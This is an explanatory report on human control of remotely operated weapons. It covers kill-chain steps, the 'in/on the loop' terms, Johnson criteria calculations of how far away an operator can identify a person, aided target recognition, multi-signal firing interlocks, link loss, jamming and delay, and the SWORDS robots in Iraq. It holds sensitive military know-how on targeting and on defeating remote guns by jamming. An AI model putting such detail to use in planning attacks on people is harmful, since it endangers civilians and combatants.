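# Human authorisation of targeting and firing in remote weapons, and the precedent of unmanned weapons from the V-2 to the Predator

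## Remote weapons, the steps of a strike and the place of the human

Remotely operated weapons are guns, missiles and bombs on uncrewed vehicles, vessels or aircraft. A person elsewhere aims and fires them. A Ukrainian unit says it held a road junction for 45 days in 2025 with one ground robot armed with a heavy machine gun, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The operator sat about 10 kilometres away and opened fire on signals from drones watching the approaches.

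The robot is a remotely operated platform, which the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines as any land, sea, air or space platform that an operator actively controls without being on it. Such a platform need not be armed. Ukrainian ground robots do about 80 percent of the supply work at the front, according to an estimate that Washington Technology attributes to the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska. Their use to hold and retake positions is newer and sped up during 2026, according to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026).

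The gun sits on a remote weapon station, a powered mount with cameras that a gunner aims and fires using a screen and a hand control. Armies also bolt these mounts to the roofs of crewed armoured vehicles, where the gunner sits a metre or two below the gun. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes the long-distance version, which Reuters journalists watched in a command centre in the Kharkiv region. Soldiers there used game-style controllers and a black-and-white video feed to sweep a tree line with machine-gun fire.

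### The steps of a strike

Armed forces break an attack into steps, and a person may be present at one step and absent at another. The American list began with General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted in October 1996 that it would soon become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moves on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the Air Force later added "engage" and "assess". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* now gives these six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain, as the procedure for targets that nobody planned for in advance.

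| Step | What people do, with their sensors | Part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something that may be a target | Target acquisition |
| Fix | Identify it and locate it precisely enough to attack | Target acquisition |
| Track | Keep it in view; if they lose it, go back to fix or find | Target acquisition |
| Target | Choose a weapon and an effect, check the restrictions, obtain approval | Target selection |
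| Engage | Confirm that the target is hostile, send the order to the weapon's operator, fire | Engagement |
| Assess | Examine the result and decide whether to attack again | Follow-up |

Acquisition and selection overlap slightly, because analysts at the fix step already judge whether what they have found is worth attacking. Approval at the target step turns that judgement into a decision. Approval often takes longest. Staff check the target against a no-strike list, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, and consult the rules of engagement.

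Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when, against whom and on whose authority its members may use weapons. Commanders write them to fit the law, national policy and the mission, so they can be stricter than the law alone. They commonly require positive identification, which means a stated degree of certainty that the target is lawful. Crews may identify a target by eye, from electronic emissions, or with the help of transponders that mark friendly aircraft.

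They also determine who may authorise a shot, and this is often not the person who fires it. Under the U.S. Air Force procedure, a commander passes the authority for planned targets to the crews who will attack them. For a target that appears later, the crew may first need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. For some politically sensitive targets, someone senior to the commander of the whole campaign must decide.

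The steps of a strike by crewed aircraft were already divided among people in different places before anyone armed a drone. During the Kosovo war of 1999, U-2 reconnaissance pilots photographed possible targets, analysts in California studied the pictures, officers in Vicenza, Italy, decided whether to strike, and other pilots near the target dropped the bombs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the fastest of these sequences took 12 minutes.

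Striking this quickly does not correct a bad identification. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings for a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Someone supposedly saw Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., controllers diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater, but US soldiers captured Hussein alive eight months later.

When the machine that spots the target also carries the weapon, the steps of a strike merge. The U.S. Air Force notes that with armed drones, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the attack may follow without a lengthy round of approvals. A ground robot can shorten the process further. On 10 December 2025, in fog that had grounded the drones, a Ukrainian brigade placed an armed robot on a road because it expected a Russian vehicle to risk the trip. NV's *Ukraine's unmanned ground vehicles are reshaping the war* reports that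 an armoured carrier appeared on the monitor of an operator more than a kilometre away, who opened fire. One person did in moments what the Kosovo procedure spread over two continents, though commanders had already made part of the decision when they chose the road.

Software can do some of the work of finding a target without changing the other steps of a strike. DevDroid, the maker of that robot, offers one mode that alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves and another that picks out people, as its representative explains in UNITED24 Media's *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*. Such alerts help with acquisition, but the operator still has to decide whether the moving figure is a soldier, a farmer or a dog, and whether to shoot.

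### In, on and out of the loop

Three stock phrases describe how much of a strike a person controls. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch published the most quoted definitions in 2012, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reproduces them.

A human is in the loop when the weapon can select a target and use force only on a person's command, as with the gun at the Ukrainian junction. A human is on the loop when the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can override it. Defences for bases and crewed ships can work this way, since missiles may arrive too fast or in too great a number for a crew to approve each shot. The Department of Defense has a category for this use, which allows only objects as targets. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks without human input. The oldest example is a mine that soldiers have laid and left, if a pressure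 plate can be said to select a target.

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than the debate about killer robots and originally had a different purpose. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced it to engineers who worked on missile fire control in the 1950s. A control loop is a circuit in which a system measures and corrects its own error, and the operator was one part of it. Two of these engineers, Birmingham and Taylor, found the human part annoyingly variable and wanted the operator's task to be, where practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier".

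The earliest printed use of "human in the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report. In 1963 Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, already listed "man out of the loop" among the catchphrases of his field. "On the loop" came much later, in a 2000 paper about devices that simulate touch. Engineers wanted people to monitor machines for safety, but the early usage did not imply that the human was there to make a moral judgement. The U.S. Air Force's 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* predicted that people would increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop of unmanned aircraft and keep the power to override them at any moment.

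Authors still define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) define a person as *in* the loop if they have complete control to start or stop the automation, and *on* the loop if they control only its planning. By that definition, a sailor who can switch off an automatic defensive gun is in the loop, whereas Human Rights Watch would say the same sailor is on it.

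DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the phrases are no longer useful. He objects that whether a human is in or on the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of keeping a safe distance from the car in front. DiNapoli also objects that the phrases set no standard for how well the human does their part. An operator who approves every target half a second after it appears, without looking, is as much "in the loop" as one who studies the picture for ten minutes.

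At least for weapons, it is easy to define the loop as selecting a particular target and firing at it, leaving out driving, flying and navigation. The missing standard of quality is harder to set, because it depends on what the operator sees and how long the operator has to act on it, which no label can convey.

### What "unmanned" can mean

The word "unmanned" causes a similar muddle, because it covers three separate conditions: nobody aboard, nobody steering, and nobody choosing the target.

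A remote weapon has nobody aboard, so the enemy can destroy it without killing its crew. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that this greatly changes who bears the risk but only slightly changes how many people an army needs, because each remotely operated robot still needs an operator.

Some unmanned vehicles can steer themselves. In November 2026, Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, described a ground robot that covered almost 20 kilometres by itself along a route its crew had scanned beforehand, which left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. The US Air Force has wanted something similar in the air. Colonel Brandon Baker, who was in charge of its remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, said that one pilot should supervise a fleet of small aircraft that largely fly themselves. Air &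 Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* reports that he called this taking the man "out of the loop" and putting him "on the loop". He was referring to flying the aircraft, and said that a person should still decide on airstrikes.

Most critics of autonomous weapons worry about nobody choosing the target. A person can still choose the target when nobody is aboard the weapon or at its controls. The gun at the junction had nobody aboard, but a person drove it and picked its targets. HistoryNet includes among early guided weapons the Kettering Bug, an American flying bomb of 1918 that a gyroscope kept on course, and among recent ones the Tomahawk cruise missile. Neither has anyone aboard or at the controls in flight, but people decide before launch what it will attack.

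Crewed weapons can also select targets automatically. A warship may have hundreds of people aboard while its defensive gun, in automatic mode, picks out the next incoming missile by itself. The presence or absence of a crew is therefore poor evidence of whether a person or a machine is choosing the targets.

### The law of war and four questions

The law of war puts the same duties on every attacker, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the concrete military advantage. The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if the target proves not to be military.

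All three duties fall on people. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, finds no treaty rule that prescribes how closely a person must control a weapon, and he infers a minimum from the duties. Whoever is responsible needs enough information about the attack and enough control over the weapon to fulfil those duties. He concedes that states have long accepted less than full control, since not every missile can be steered in flight and armies leave mines unattended for long periods.

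McFarland's minimum suggests what to ask about any weapon, remote or not:

1. Where is the human?
2. What does the human see of the target and of the people near it?
3. When does the last human decision fall, that is, the last moment at which a person can still choose, change or cancel the target?
4. Once the weapon is on its way, can anyone still call off the attack? If not, the last human decision falls at launch or earlier.

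The operator of the gun at the junction was 10 kilometres away, relied on the robot's cameras and the drones' reports, and made the last decision when firing. An operator cannot recall a bullet, but it arrives within seconds, and an operator who sees a mistake can stop the burst.

The B-1 over Baghdad had a crew aboard, who received the target twelve minutes before the bombs hit. The target was based on someone else's sighting, and the crew could not see who was inside the buildings below. Their last decision was to release the bombs, which nobody could call back after that. Although the crew were much closer to the target than the robot's operator, they knew less about who was there.

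## How a remote operator finds and identifies a target

A remote operator learns about a target mostly from a screen, so what the cameras can show limits what the operator can sensibly decide. The US Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station, or CROWS, is a widespread example. *Army sees 10,000 CROWS manufactured* (Doell, 2012) reported the ten-thousandth unit in March 2012. CROWS usually sits on a crewed vehicle, but Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots* reports that Army engineers have also made wireless kits for it and worked on them with an uncrewed test vehicle. The wireless version uses the same cameras, but the radio link adds some delay.

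### What reaches the screen

CROWS has a daytime video camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder on a stabilised mount, according to the Army's *Equipment Piece of the Week* (2012). The thermal camera forms its picture from the heat that objects give off, so it works in complete darkness. The rangefinder measures the distance to the target, which the fire-control computer needs to allow for the bullet's drop. Stabilisation holds the gun and cameras steady while the vehicle moves. Army Guide's *M 153 Protector CROWS II* adds that the sights stay on the target even when the gun tilts up to allow for that drop. The day camera has a view up to 45 degrees wide for watching an area and more than 30 times optical magnification for a close look.

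Thermal images are hard for an untrained person to interpret, and they do not show paint or colour. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) describes a 2003 test on tanks in which observers needed about 50% more detail in infrared than in visible light. The researcher who ran the test suspected that the missing paint was the reason. If so, a coloured armband would presumably vanish too, and in some wars soldiers use armbands to tell the two sides apart.

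A gunner with their head out of a hatch can look around and listen. A spokesperson for Leonardo, which makes remote turrets, conceded in Shephard's *Expanded Options* (2023) that crews of remote stations are less aware of their surroundings than crews of manned ones. Manufacturers have added panoramic sights and cameras around the vehicle, which have made up much of the loss, according to Asian Military Review's *Remote Firepower*.

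A drone overhead gives the operator a second view. Rafael, an Israeli manufacturer, has built drones into its turrets to gather intelligence, and the operator at the Ukrainian road junction relied on drones to know when to open fire. A drone can look behind a wall or a tree line. It also shows the target from another angle. In one study that Sjaardema and colleagues cite, the rate of correct identification of the same aircraft varied by as much as 60 percent with the viewing angle. With two views, however, the operator has to make sure that both screens show the same person.

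### The Johnson criteria

The usual rule of thumb for how much detail an observer needs comes from John Johnson, who worked at a US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. In 1958 he was studying image intensifiers, devices that brighten a dim scene. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes his method. Johnson moved a target away until trained observers could only just detect it. He then put a pattern of bars in the same view, with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observers could only just separate them. He counted how many line pairs, each a dark bar and the light gap beside it, would fit across the target's smallest dimension. He repeated this for harder tasks, up to identification.

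The answers were roughly the same for nine military targets, eight vehicles or guns and one standing soldier. An engineer could therefore test a camera with a test chart of bars and predict its useful range, without trying it on real tanks in a field.

| Task | What the observer can tell | Johnson's average, 1958 | Standing soldier, 1958 | Revision of 1974 | ACQUIRE model, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
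| Detection | Something is there | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Orientation | Roughly how it is shaped and which way it points | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | not used |
| Recognition | Its class, such as a truck or a man | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Identification | Its type, as exactly as the observer's knowledge allows | 6.4 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The familiar figures of 1, 4 and 6.4 are correct as Johnson's averages, but a person is harder than average to detect and to identify. In their 1974 revision, Johnson and Walter Lawson added that observers succeed "half the time" at these values, extended the method to thermal cameras, and warned against treating the numbers as rigid.

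Donohue criticises Johnson's original paper for not defining detection, recognition or identification, and for publishing neither the raw data nor the experience of the observers. The meanings in the table come from later writers. Sjaardema and colleagues note that nobody at first expected the figures to be used outside the Army's night-vision branch.

### A worked example

Suppose a camera is 1,920 pixels wide and the operator has zoomed in to a view 2 degrees across. This is realistic, because the narrowest view on CROWS is about a degree and a half, if its magnification is measured from its widest view. At 1 kilometre the picture covers about 35 metres, so a person half a metre wide spans about 27 pixels. A line pair needs at least two pixels, one dark and one light, so the person spans nearly 14 line pairs.

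The 1974 revision also supplied a formula for the chance of success when the observer has unlimited time to look:

$$P = \frac{(N/N_{50})^{E}}{1+(N/N_{50})^{E}}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,(N/N_{50})$$

Here *N* is the number of line pairs across the target and *N*₅₀ is the number at which observers succeed half the time. The table below applies the formula with Johnson's values for a standing soldier.

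| View and distance | Width of scene | Line pairs across the person | Chance of detecting | Chance of recognising a person | Chance of identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees at 1 km | 35 m | 14 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 89% |
| 2 degrees at 3 km | 105 m | 4.6 | nearly 100% | 66% | 15% |
| 20 degrees at 1 km | 353 m | 1.4 | 42% | 5% | under 1% |

At 3 kilometres the operator will probably recognise a human being but will rarely be able to tell what kind of person it is. In the wide view at 1 kilometre, a person spans 1.4 line pairs, which is enough for detection by Johnson's average but just short of the 1.5 he found for detecting a soldier.

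These figures are optimistic because they assume that haze, blur, video compression and a shaking mount do not degrade the image, and that the operator can search for as long as necessary. In the same family of models, an operator who searches for the average time needed to find a target will find only about 63 percent of the targets they would eventually find.

Narrowing the camera's field of view from 20 degrees to 2 shows a person in ten times as much detail but removes about 99 percent of the scene. If the camera is centred on a man 1 kilometre away, a child standing 20 metres to one side of him is outside the narrow view. The operator needs the narrow view to identify the man and the wide view to see who else is nearby, and the law of war requires attention to both.

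In practice operators switch back and forth between wide and narrow views. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) describes an observer who searches in a wide view and zooms in to check anything interesting. In the US Army's search experiments, observers with a good camera and plenty of targets typically changed view three times before they found one. With a poor camera or few targets they changed many more times. Because operators can zoom in to check, the threshold for detection can be as low as one line pair. A detection at that level is mostly a reason to zoom in, and most turn out to be bushes, rocks or other harmless objects.

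### What later models changed

Johnson's 1958 paper did not account for clutter, the confusing objects around a target. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which observers needed only 0.5 line pairs to detect a target in a plain scene but 2.5 in a cluttered one. The wide view in the example would therefore be enough to detect a person in an empty field, but not one among market stalls. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs estimate that clutter can reduce the distance at which an observer finds a target by up to a factor of four, which is a larger effect than almost any improvement to the camera could have.

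The ACQUIRE model of 1990 used a target's height as well as its width. Army modellers came to use the square root of the visible area, so a person 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide counts as 0.95 metres across. The person at 3 kilometres then scores 8.7, well above the model's threshold of 6.0 for identification, although the picture is no better. The 6.0 comes from tests of telling one vehicle from another, and the Army has since had to measure separate thresholds for people.

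In 2004, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs proposed a more fundamental change, the targeting task performance metric. Johnson's method rates a camera by the finest bars an observer can see through it. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs object that this ignores how clearly the camera shows coarser detail. Digital sharpening, for instance, can make a tank easier to identify without making finer bars visible. Their metric adds up, across all sizes of detail, how far the target's contrast exceeds the minimum the eye needs. They found that Johnson's criteria generally underrate digital cameras, so counting pixels, as in the example above, gives only a rough answer.

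All of these models predict the average over a group of operators, not what a particular operator will see. In the 1960s, Herschel Self studied people searching pictures and found that some observers were consistently two or three times faster than others with equal training.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs also point out in the 2004 report that the distance at which a camera can identify a tank depends on which other tanks it might be confused with. Analysts often ask how far away a given camera can identify a Russian T-72, but the question is incomplete unless it names the alternatives. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s, while Egypt, an American ally, owned both American M60s and Russian T-62s. A T-72 looks very like a T-62 and not much like an M60, so a gunner would have had to be closer to tell enemy from ally if the Egyptians had brought T-62s.

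### From a clear picture to a lawful target

Identification in Johnson's sense means naming the type of thing in the picture, whereas the positive identification required by rules of engagement concerns whether it is a lawful target. Naming the type is often enough to establish that a tank is a lawful target, but it may not be enough for a person, because a civilian may look exactly like a fighter.

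A camera can sometimes show a weapon. In *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, Adomeit (2012) recorded a person holding each of 13 objects, including rifles, an axe and a shovel, and asked 17 observers to name them from the infrared pictures with no time limit. He provisionally found that an observer needs 2.5 line pairs across the object to tell that the person is carrying something, 3.5 to tell a weapon from civilian equipment and 5 to name the object, taking its critical size as 24 centimetres.

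The camera in the worked example would put 6.6 line pairs on such an object at 1 kilometre and 2.2 at 3 kilometres. At 3 kilometres, an operator could probably recognise a person but not tell whether that person was carrying anything. A thermal camera 640 pixels wide, the size Vollmerhausen and Jacobs use for one of their calculations, would put at most 2.2 line pairs on the object at 1 kilometre.

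Adomeit writes that there is no direct way to tell friend from foe when the enemy does not fight as a regular army, and that a carried weapon is only a clue. A man with a rifle might be a fighter, a policeman, a shepherd guarding his flock or an ally who has wandered out of his sector. A sharper image helps the operator tell these apart only if the difference is visible.

The rules of engagement determine what the operator needs to establish before firing. The US Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020) describes two grounds. If the proper authority has declared a force hostile, its members are targets because of who they are, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. The operator then has to establish that the person belongs to that force, and a uniform or a type of vehicle may be good evidence. Otherwise, the person must commit a hostile act, such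 as an attack on US forces, or show hostile intent, which means threatening an imminent use of force. A single image is weak evidence of intent. Several minutes of video are better because they may show whether a man is digging a ditch or burying a bomb, though the two can look alike for most of that time.

Besides the picture, a command post may also draw on intercepted radio traffic, radar emissions, informants' reports, the known positions of friendly units, or earlier surveillance of the same place. Any of these can mislead. The speakers in an intercepted conversation may be mistaken, and a photograph of a vehicle goes out of date when the vehicle moves. An operator usually cannot check this material and has to trust the people who pass it on, so it is important that they say how sure they are and separate what they saw from what they inferred.

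Soldiers can also get evidence by issuing a warning. At a checkpoint they may use signs, loudspeakers, lasers or warning shots to slow an approaching car, and according to the handbook, the driver's reaction is a clue to intent. A remote operator needs the right equipment to do this, and in 2012 the Army still listed such warning devices as potential enhancements to CROWS. But an operator who is in no personal danger can often wait to see what the driver does, which a soldier standing in the road may not be able to do.

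US forces commonly call the standard for identifying a target "reasonable certainty" and attach no number to it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. The probabilities in Johnson's tradition cannot supply that threshold. An 89 percent chance of identification means that observers shown a set of known targets would name 89 percent of them correctly, not that a particular man on the screen has an 89 percent probability of being a fighter.

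### Software that points out targets

Aided target recognition software scans the video for shapes, heat or movement that resemble a target, discards those that look like background, and marks the rest on the operator's screen. It may then track each candidate, attach a label such as "person" or "tank", and rank the candidates for the operator's attention. In 2012, CROWS could already scan a sector and track a target automatically, but the gunner still had to find the target.

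There is a strong case for such help with searching, because people search badly. Self found that few observers searched a scene systematically until a quick first look had failed. They checked likely places repeatedly, forgot which areas they had covered, and could miss a clearly visible target for minutes if it was somewhere unexpected. Software can search unlikely places without getting bored. Combined with radar, it can also reduce the need to choose between seeing detail and seeing the surroundings. Scott Thompson, an executive at the weapons company Smartshooter, told Sanchez (2023), in *Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations*, that adding a radar to its remote gun widened the area the operator could watch while software assisted with targeting.

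The best-known dispute about this technology concerned the US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) in 2019. The Army wanted to use machine learning to let ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least three times faster" than the existing manual process, according to a notice quoted in Army Technology. After press reports of a gun that would choose its own targets, the Department of Defense responded that people would still decide on any lethal action and could veto the machine's proposals.

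Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was worried by the word "veto". He did not think a person who could only refuse a target chosen by the weapon had meaningful human control. In his view, a person must deliberate on the legitimacy of each target before firing.

Whether Sharkey's objection applied to ATLAS depended on where the time would be saved. Suppose a gunner takes 20 seconds to find the target and aim, then 10 to judge whether to fire. Software that found the target and aimed instantly would make the process three times faster without shortening the judgement. If judgement took 15 of the 30 seconds, however, the process could not become three times faster unless the judgement was shortened too. The quoted aim covered the whole sequence from acquiring to engaging and set no minimum time for the human part,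 so Sharkey had reason to worry even if the Army intended only to speed up the search.

Robert Testa, who led technical work on remote weapons at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, said some years before ATLAS that his team could easily have made existing guns aim and fire by themselves. But he told Mobility Engineering Technology that the sensors and processors of the time would have given "little or no assurance" about what the gun was shooting at. Software can now label a person or a rifle far more reliably, so his remark is no longer good evidence of what it can recognise. Whether the person is a lawful target, however, may still depend on facts that are not in the image.

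Some armed forces already use guns with such software. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that DoDAAM introduced in 2010, detects and tracks intruders by itself. The company's chief executive told Asian Military Review that it guards the Korean demilitarised zone and sites in the Middle East. A human starts the firing in these deployments, although DoDAAM's engineers suggest that the gun could act entirely alone. In Ukraine, DevDroid's alerts for movement and people also automate part of the search but leave the firing to a person, who may trust the box on the screen too much.

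## How a remotely operated gun is fired, and what stops it from firing

Once the operator of a remote gun has decided that the figure on the screen is a lawful target, nobody else needs to approve the shot if the rules of engagement already cover it, whereas commanders and lawyers may have to approve an air strike. A soldier with a rifle then moves a safety catch and pulls a trigger, but the operator of a remote gun does both by sending signals, which may cross a radio link and several computers. Engineers have to ensure that the gun fires when the operator wants it to, and that a broken wire or a software fault cannot fire it at any other time.

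### From decision to shot

The usual safeguard is to require several signals before the gun can fire. A 2024 patent, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement*, describes such a design by Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace, the Norwegian company that makes CROWS. The gun fires only if three signals are present at once, each on its own channel. One enables the weapon, one arms it and one works the trigger.

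The operator arms the gun with a physical switch. The arming signal passes through a hardware barrier, a circuit that a fault in the targeting software cannot close. A return signal shows the operator the state of the arming circuit on the gun, which may differ from the position of the switch.

Kongsberg reasons that a fault in one unit cannot fire the gun, because at least two others would have to fail in the same short interval. If each of three barriers wrongly let a signal through once in 1,000 missions, and they failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion missions. Sharing a power supply that can upset all three may make joint failure much more frequent, so designers try to give the barriers as little in common as possible.

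These barriers protect against faults but not against human mistakes. A safety briefing for NDIA, an American defence industry association, lists "inadvertent firing" and "erroneous firing" as separate hazards of unmanned systems. If an operator mistakes a farmer for a soldier, all three signals still arrive correctly and the gun fires as designed.

Kongsberg distinguishes five levels of automation:

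| Level | Who finds the target | Who decides to fire | Who works the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Teleoperation | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| 2. Assisted operation | Operator, with software aids | Operator | Operator |
| 3. Semi-autonomous acquisition | Software, for the operator to inspect | Operator | Operator |
| 4. Semi-autonomous engagement | Software | Operator, using what the software sends | Software |
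| 5. Pre-authorised engagement | Software | Operator, in advance, for example for a class of object in a set area | Software, while a person supervises |

At level 4 the software locks on to a target and requests authorisation, which the operator gives by arming the gun. Before firing, the software checks that it has tracked the target without a break, that the operator responded within a time limit and that the system has stayed stable. Without these checks, the gun might shoot someone else who had walked into the spot where the approved target was. But the checks establish only that the target is the same, so they would not stop the gun from firing at a man who had since dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The software notifies the operator just before it fires, and the operator can withdraw the arming signal, but this protects the man only if the operator has seen him surrender.

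What the operator sees may depend on the radio. Live video needs a high-bandwidth link, which has a fairly short range. Automation makes the operator less dependent on such a link at levels 4 and 5, so Kongsberg runs those levels over a second radio that covers more ground but carries less data. The operator may then get still images, a position on a map and the software's label for the target. This may be enough for approving a shot at a tank, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a man shows hostile intent.

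### When the link fails

Designers must decide in advance what the robot will do if the link drops, because the operator can no longer send it commands. The safe response for the gun is to cease fire. Kongsberg's system tests each channel continuously, and a severe fault removes one of the signals the gun needs to fire.

Designers also have to choose how long the signal can drop out before the system treats the link as lost. Radio contact with a ground vehicle drops out briefly as it passes behind walls and banks, so too short a limit would keep disabling the gun needlessly. Too long a limit would leave the gun able to fire while nobody can stop it. An M2 Browning heavy machine gun fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so a burst that continued for two seconds after the link failed would fire about 17 more rounds.

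The vehicle's best response when the link is lost is less obvious. If it stays where it is, the link may come back or a drone may fly over to relay the signal, but the enemy may also capture it. If it drives back to base, it has to steer with nobody watching. It could run over a wounded soldier or lead enemy drones to its crew. The NDIA briefing lists both unsafe returns to base and capture by the enemy as hazards. The right choice depends on the terrain and on who is nearby, so a commander may need to set it for each mission.

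Ceasing fire is safe for bystanders and friendly troops in front of the gun, but it can endanger troops who rely on the gun for protection. An enemy can stop a remote gun from firing by jamming its link, without having to hit it. The more reliably the gun stops when it loses the link, the more reliably jamming works. If the gun has replaced the infantry at a crossroads, jamming it leaves the crossroads undefended.

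Armies can make the link harder to break. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Ukrainian crews use Starlink satellite terminals backed up by radios and airborne relays, but it still calls communications a major vulnerability of ground robots. Automatic steering can keep a vehicle moving when its link is jammed, but it does not replace the person who authorises the shot.

The remaining option is to let the gun keep firing on its own within preset limits. Jamming would then no longer stop the gun, but it would also prevent anyone from calling a halt. Kongsberg still requires a working radio link at level 5, the most automatic version, so that a person can interrupt the weapon. An enemy who jammed that link could therefore stop the gun from firing.

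### The arithmetic of delay

A working link still takes time to carry the picture to the operator and the command back to the gun. The table shows how far a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves during that time. The last column is for a case in which the gun is already firing 500 rounds a minute when a child steps into view, and the operator needs half a second to react.

| Delay, there and back | Distance the person walks | Rounds fired before the gun stops |
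|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds, a good radio link | 0.3 m | about 6 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.75 m | about 8 |
| 2 seconds, a slow satellite link | 3 m | about 21 |

Even 0.3 metres matters for aiming, because a person half a metre wide who walks that far across the view will have moved just clear of a shot aimed at the middle of their image. Gunners already aim ahead of moving targets, because a heavy machine-gun bullet takes around a second and a half to travel a kilometre. A fire-control computer can allow for a steady delay in the same way. Tracking software on the robot can follow a target with almost no delay, so the operator only has to choose it.

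No computer can correct for a change in the situation that the operator has not yet seen. With a two-second delay, some of what the operator is judging is already out of date, and any order to stop reaches the gun later still.

In *Pandora's Box* (2010), Shay, a US Army officer, calculated the delay in controlling a robot from another continent, assuming a satellite link 22,300 miles up. The link adds about a quarter of a second in each direction, so a robot moving at a slow walk would travel 18 inches before it could be stopped, even if the operator reacted instantly. That is enough to hit a bomb just around a corner. She concluded that the operator had to be near the robot, and within a few dozen yards in a city, because concrete and steel weaken the radio signal.

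Her arithmetic is right for that satellite, but Starlink satellites orbit only about 550 kilometres up, so the trip up and down takes about four thousandths of a second. Most of the remaining delay comes from processing the video and passing it through networks. Shay also worried that an operator close to the robot would be distracted by threats to their own safety. An operator in a distant shelter faces less of that distraction but depends more on the link.

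### SWORDS in Iraq

In the summer of 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Remote Reconnaissance Direct Action System) to Iraq. Each was a tracked Talon robot, made by Foster-Miller, fitted with an M249 light machine gun. SWORDS fired only when an operator pressed a button after identifying a target on video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Bob Quinn, who managed the Talon line, told the newspaper that the only difference from an ordinary soldier was that the weapon might be half a mile from the operator's shoulder.

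In April 2008, Popular Mechanics reported the version most people heard, that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once because a gun had moved without a command. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) turned this into a joke about a robot rebellion. Danger Room then checked with the people involved for *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), and Kevin Fahey, the Army official whose remarks had started the story, replied that SWORDS was still deployed.

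Foster-Miller's spokesperson, Cynthia Black, admitted that the robot had moved without a command three times, but said all three incidents happened before its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, testers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours, until it shut off its overheating motor and slid back down. The company then added redundant wiring and double soldering.

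The accounts differ on which part moved. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that Fahey said the turret moved. Almost a decade later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis had moved at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. But Fahey said that no gun had ever fired by itself, and none of these accounts contradicts him.

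SWORDS does not seem to have fired at an enemy either. Shay quotes Duane Gotvald, deputy manager of the Army and Marine robotics office, who said that a division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but the gun had "not yet been used" in combat. She wrote in 2010 that the trial had ended without a shot.

The robots hardly moved in Iraq because commanders kept them behind sandbags as fixed guns. Quinn asked why the Army did not just put the gun on a tripod. Fahey said "everybody lost confidence in it" and blamed the rush to meet an urgent request, which had left too little time for thorough engineering.

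Months before the stories about moving guns, limited funding was already holding up 80 more robots that the Army had approved, according to a spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007). Quinn said the Army had not worked out tactics for armed robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with. Critics mentioned in *Gun-toting robots* pointed out that someone could throw a blanket over a SWORDS, or load it into a truck and drive away.

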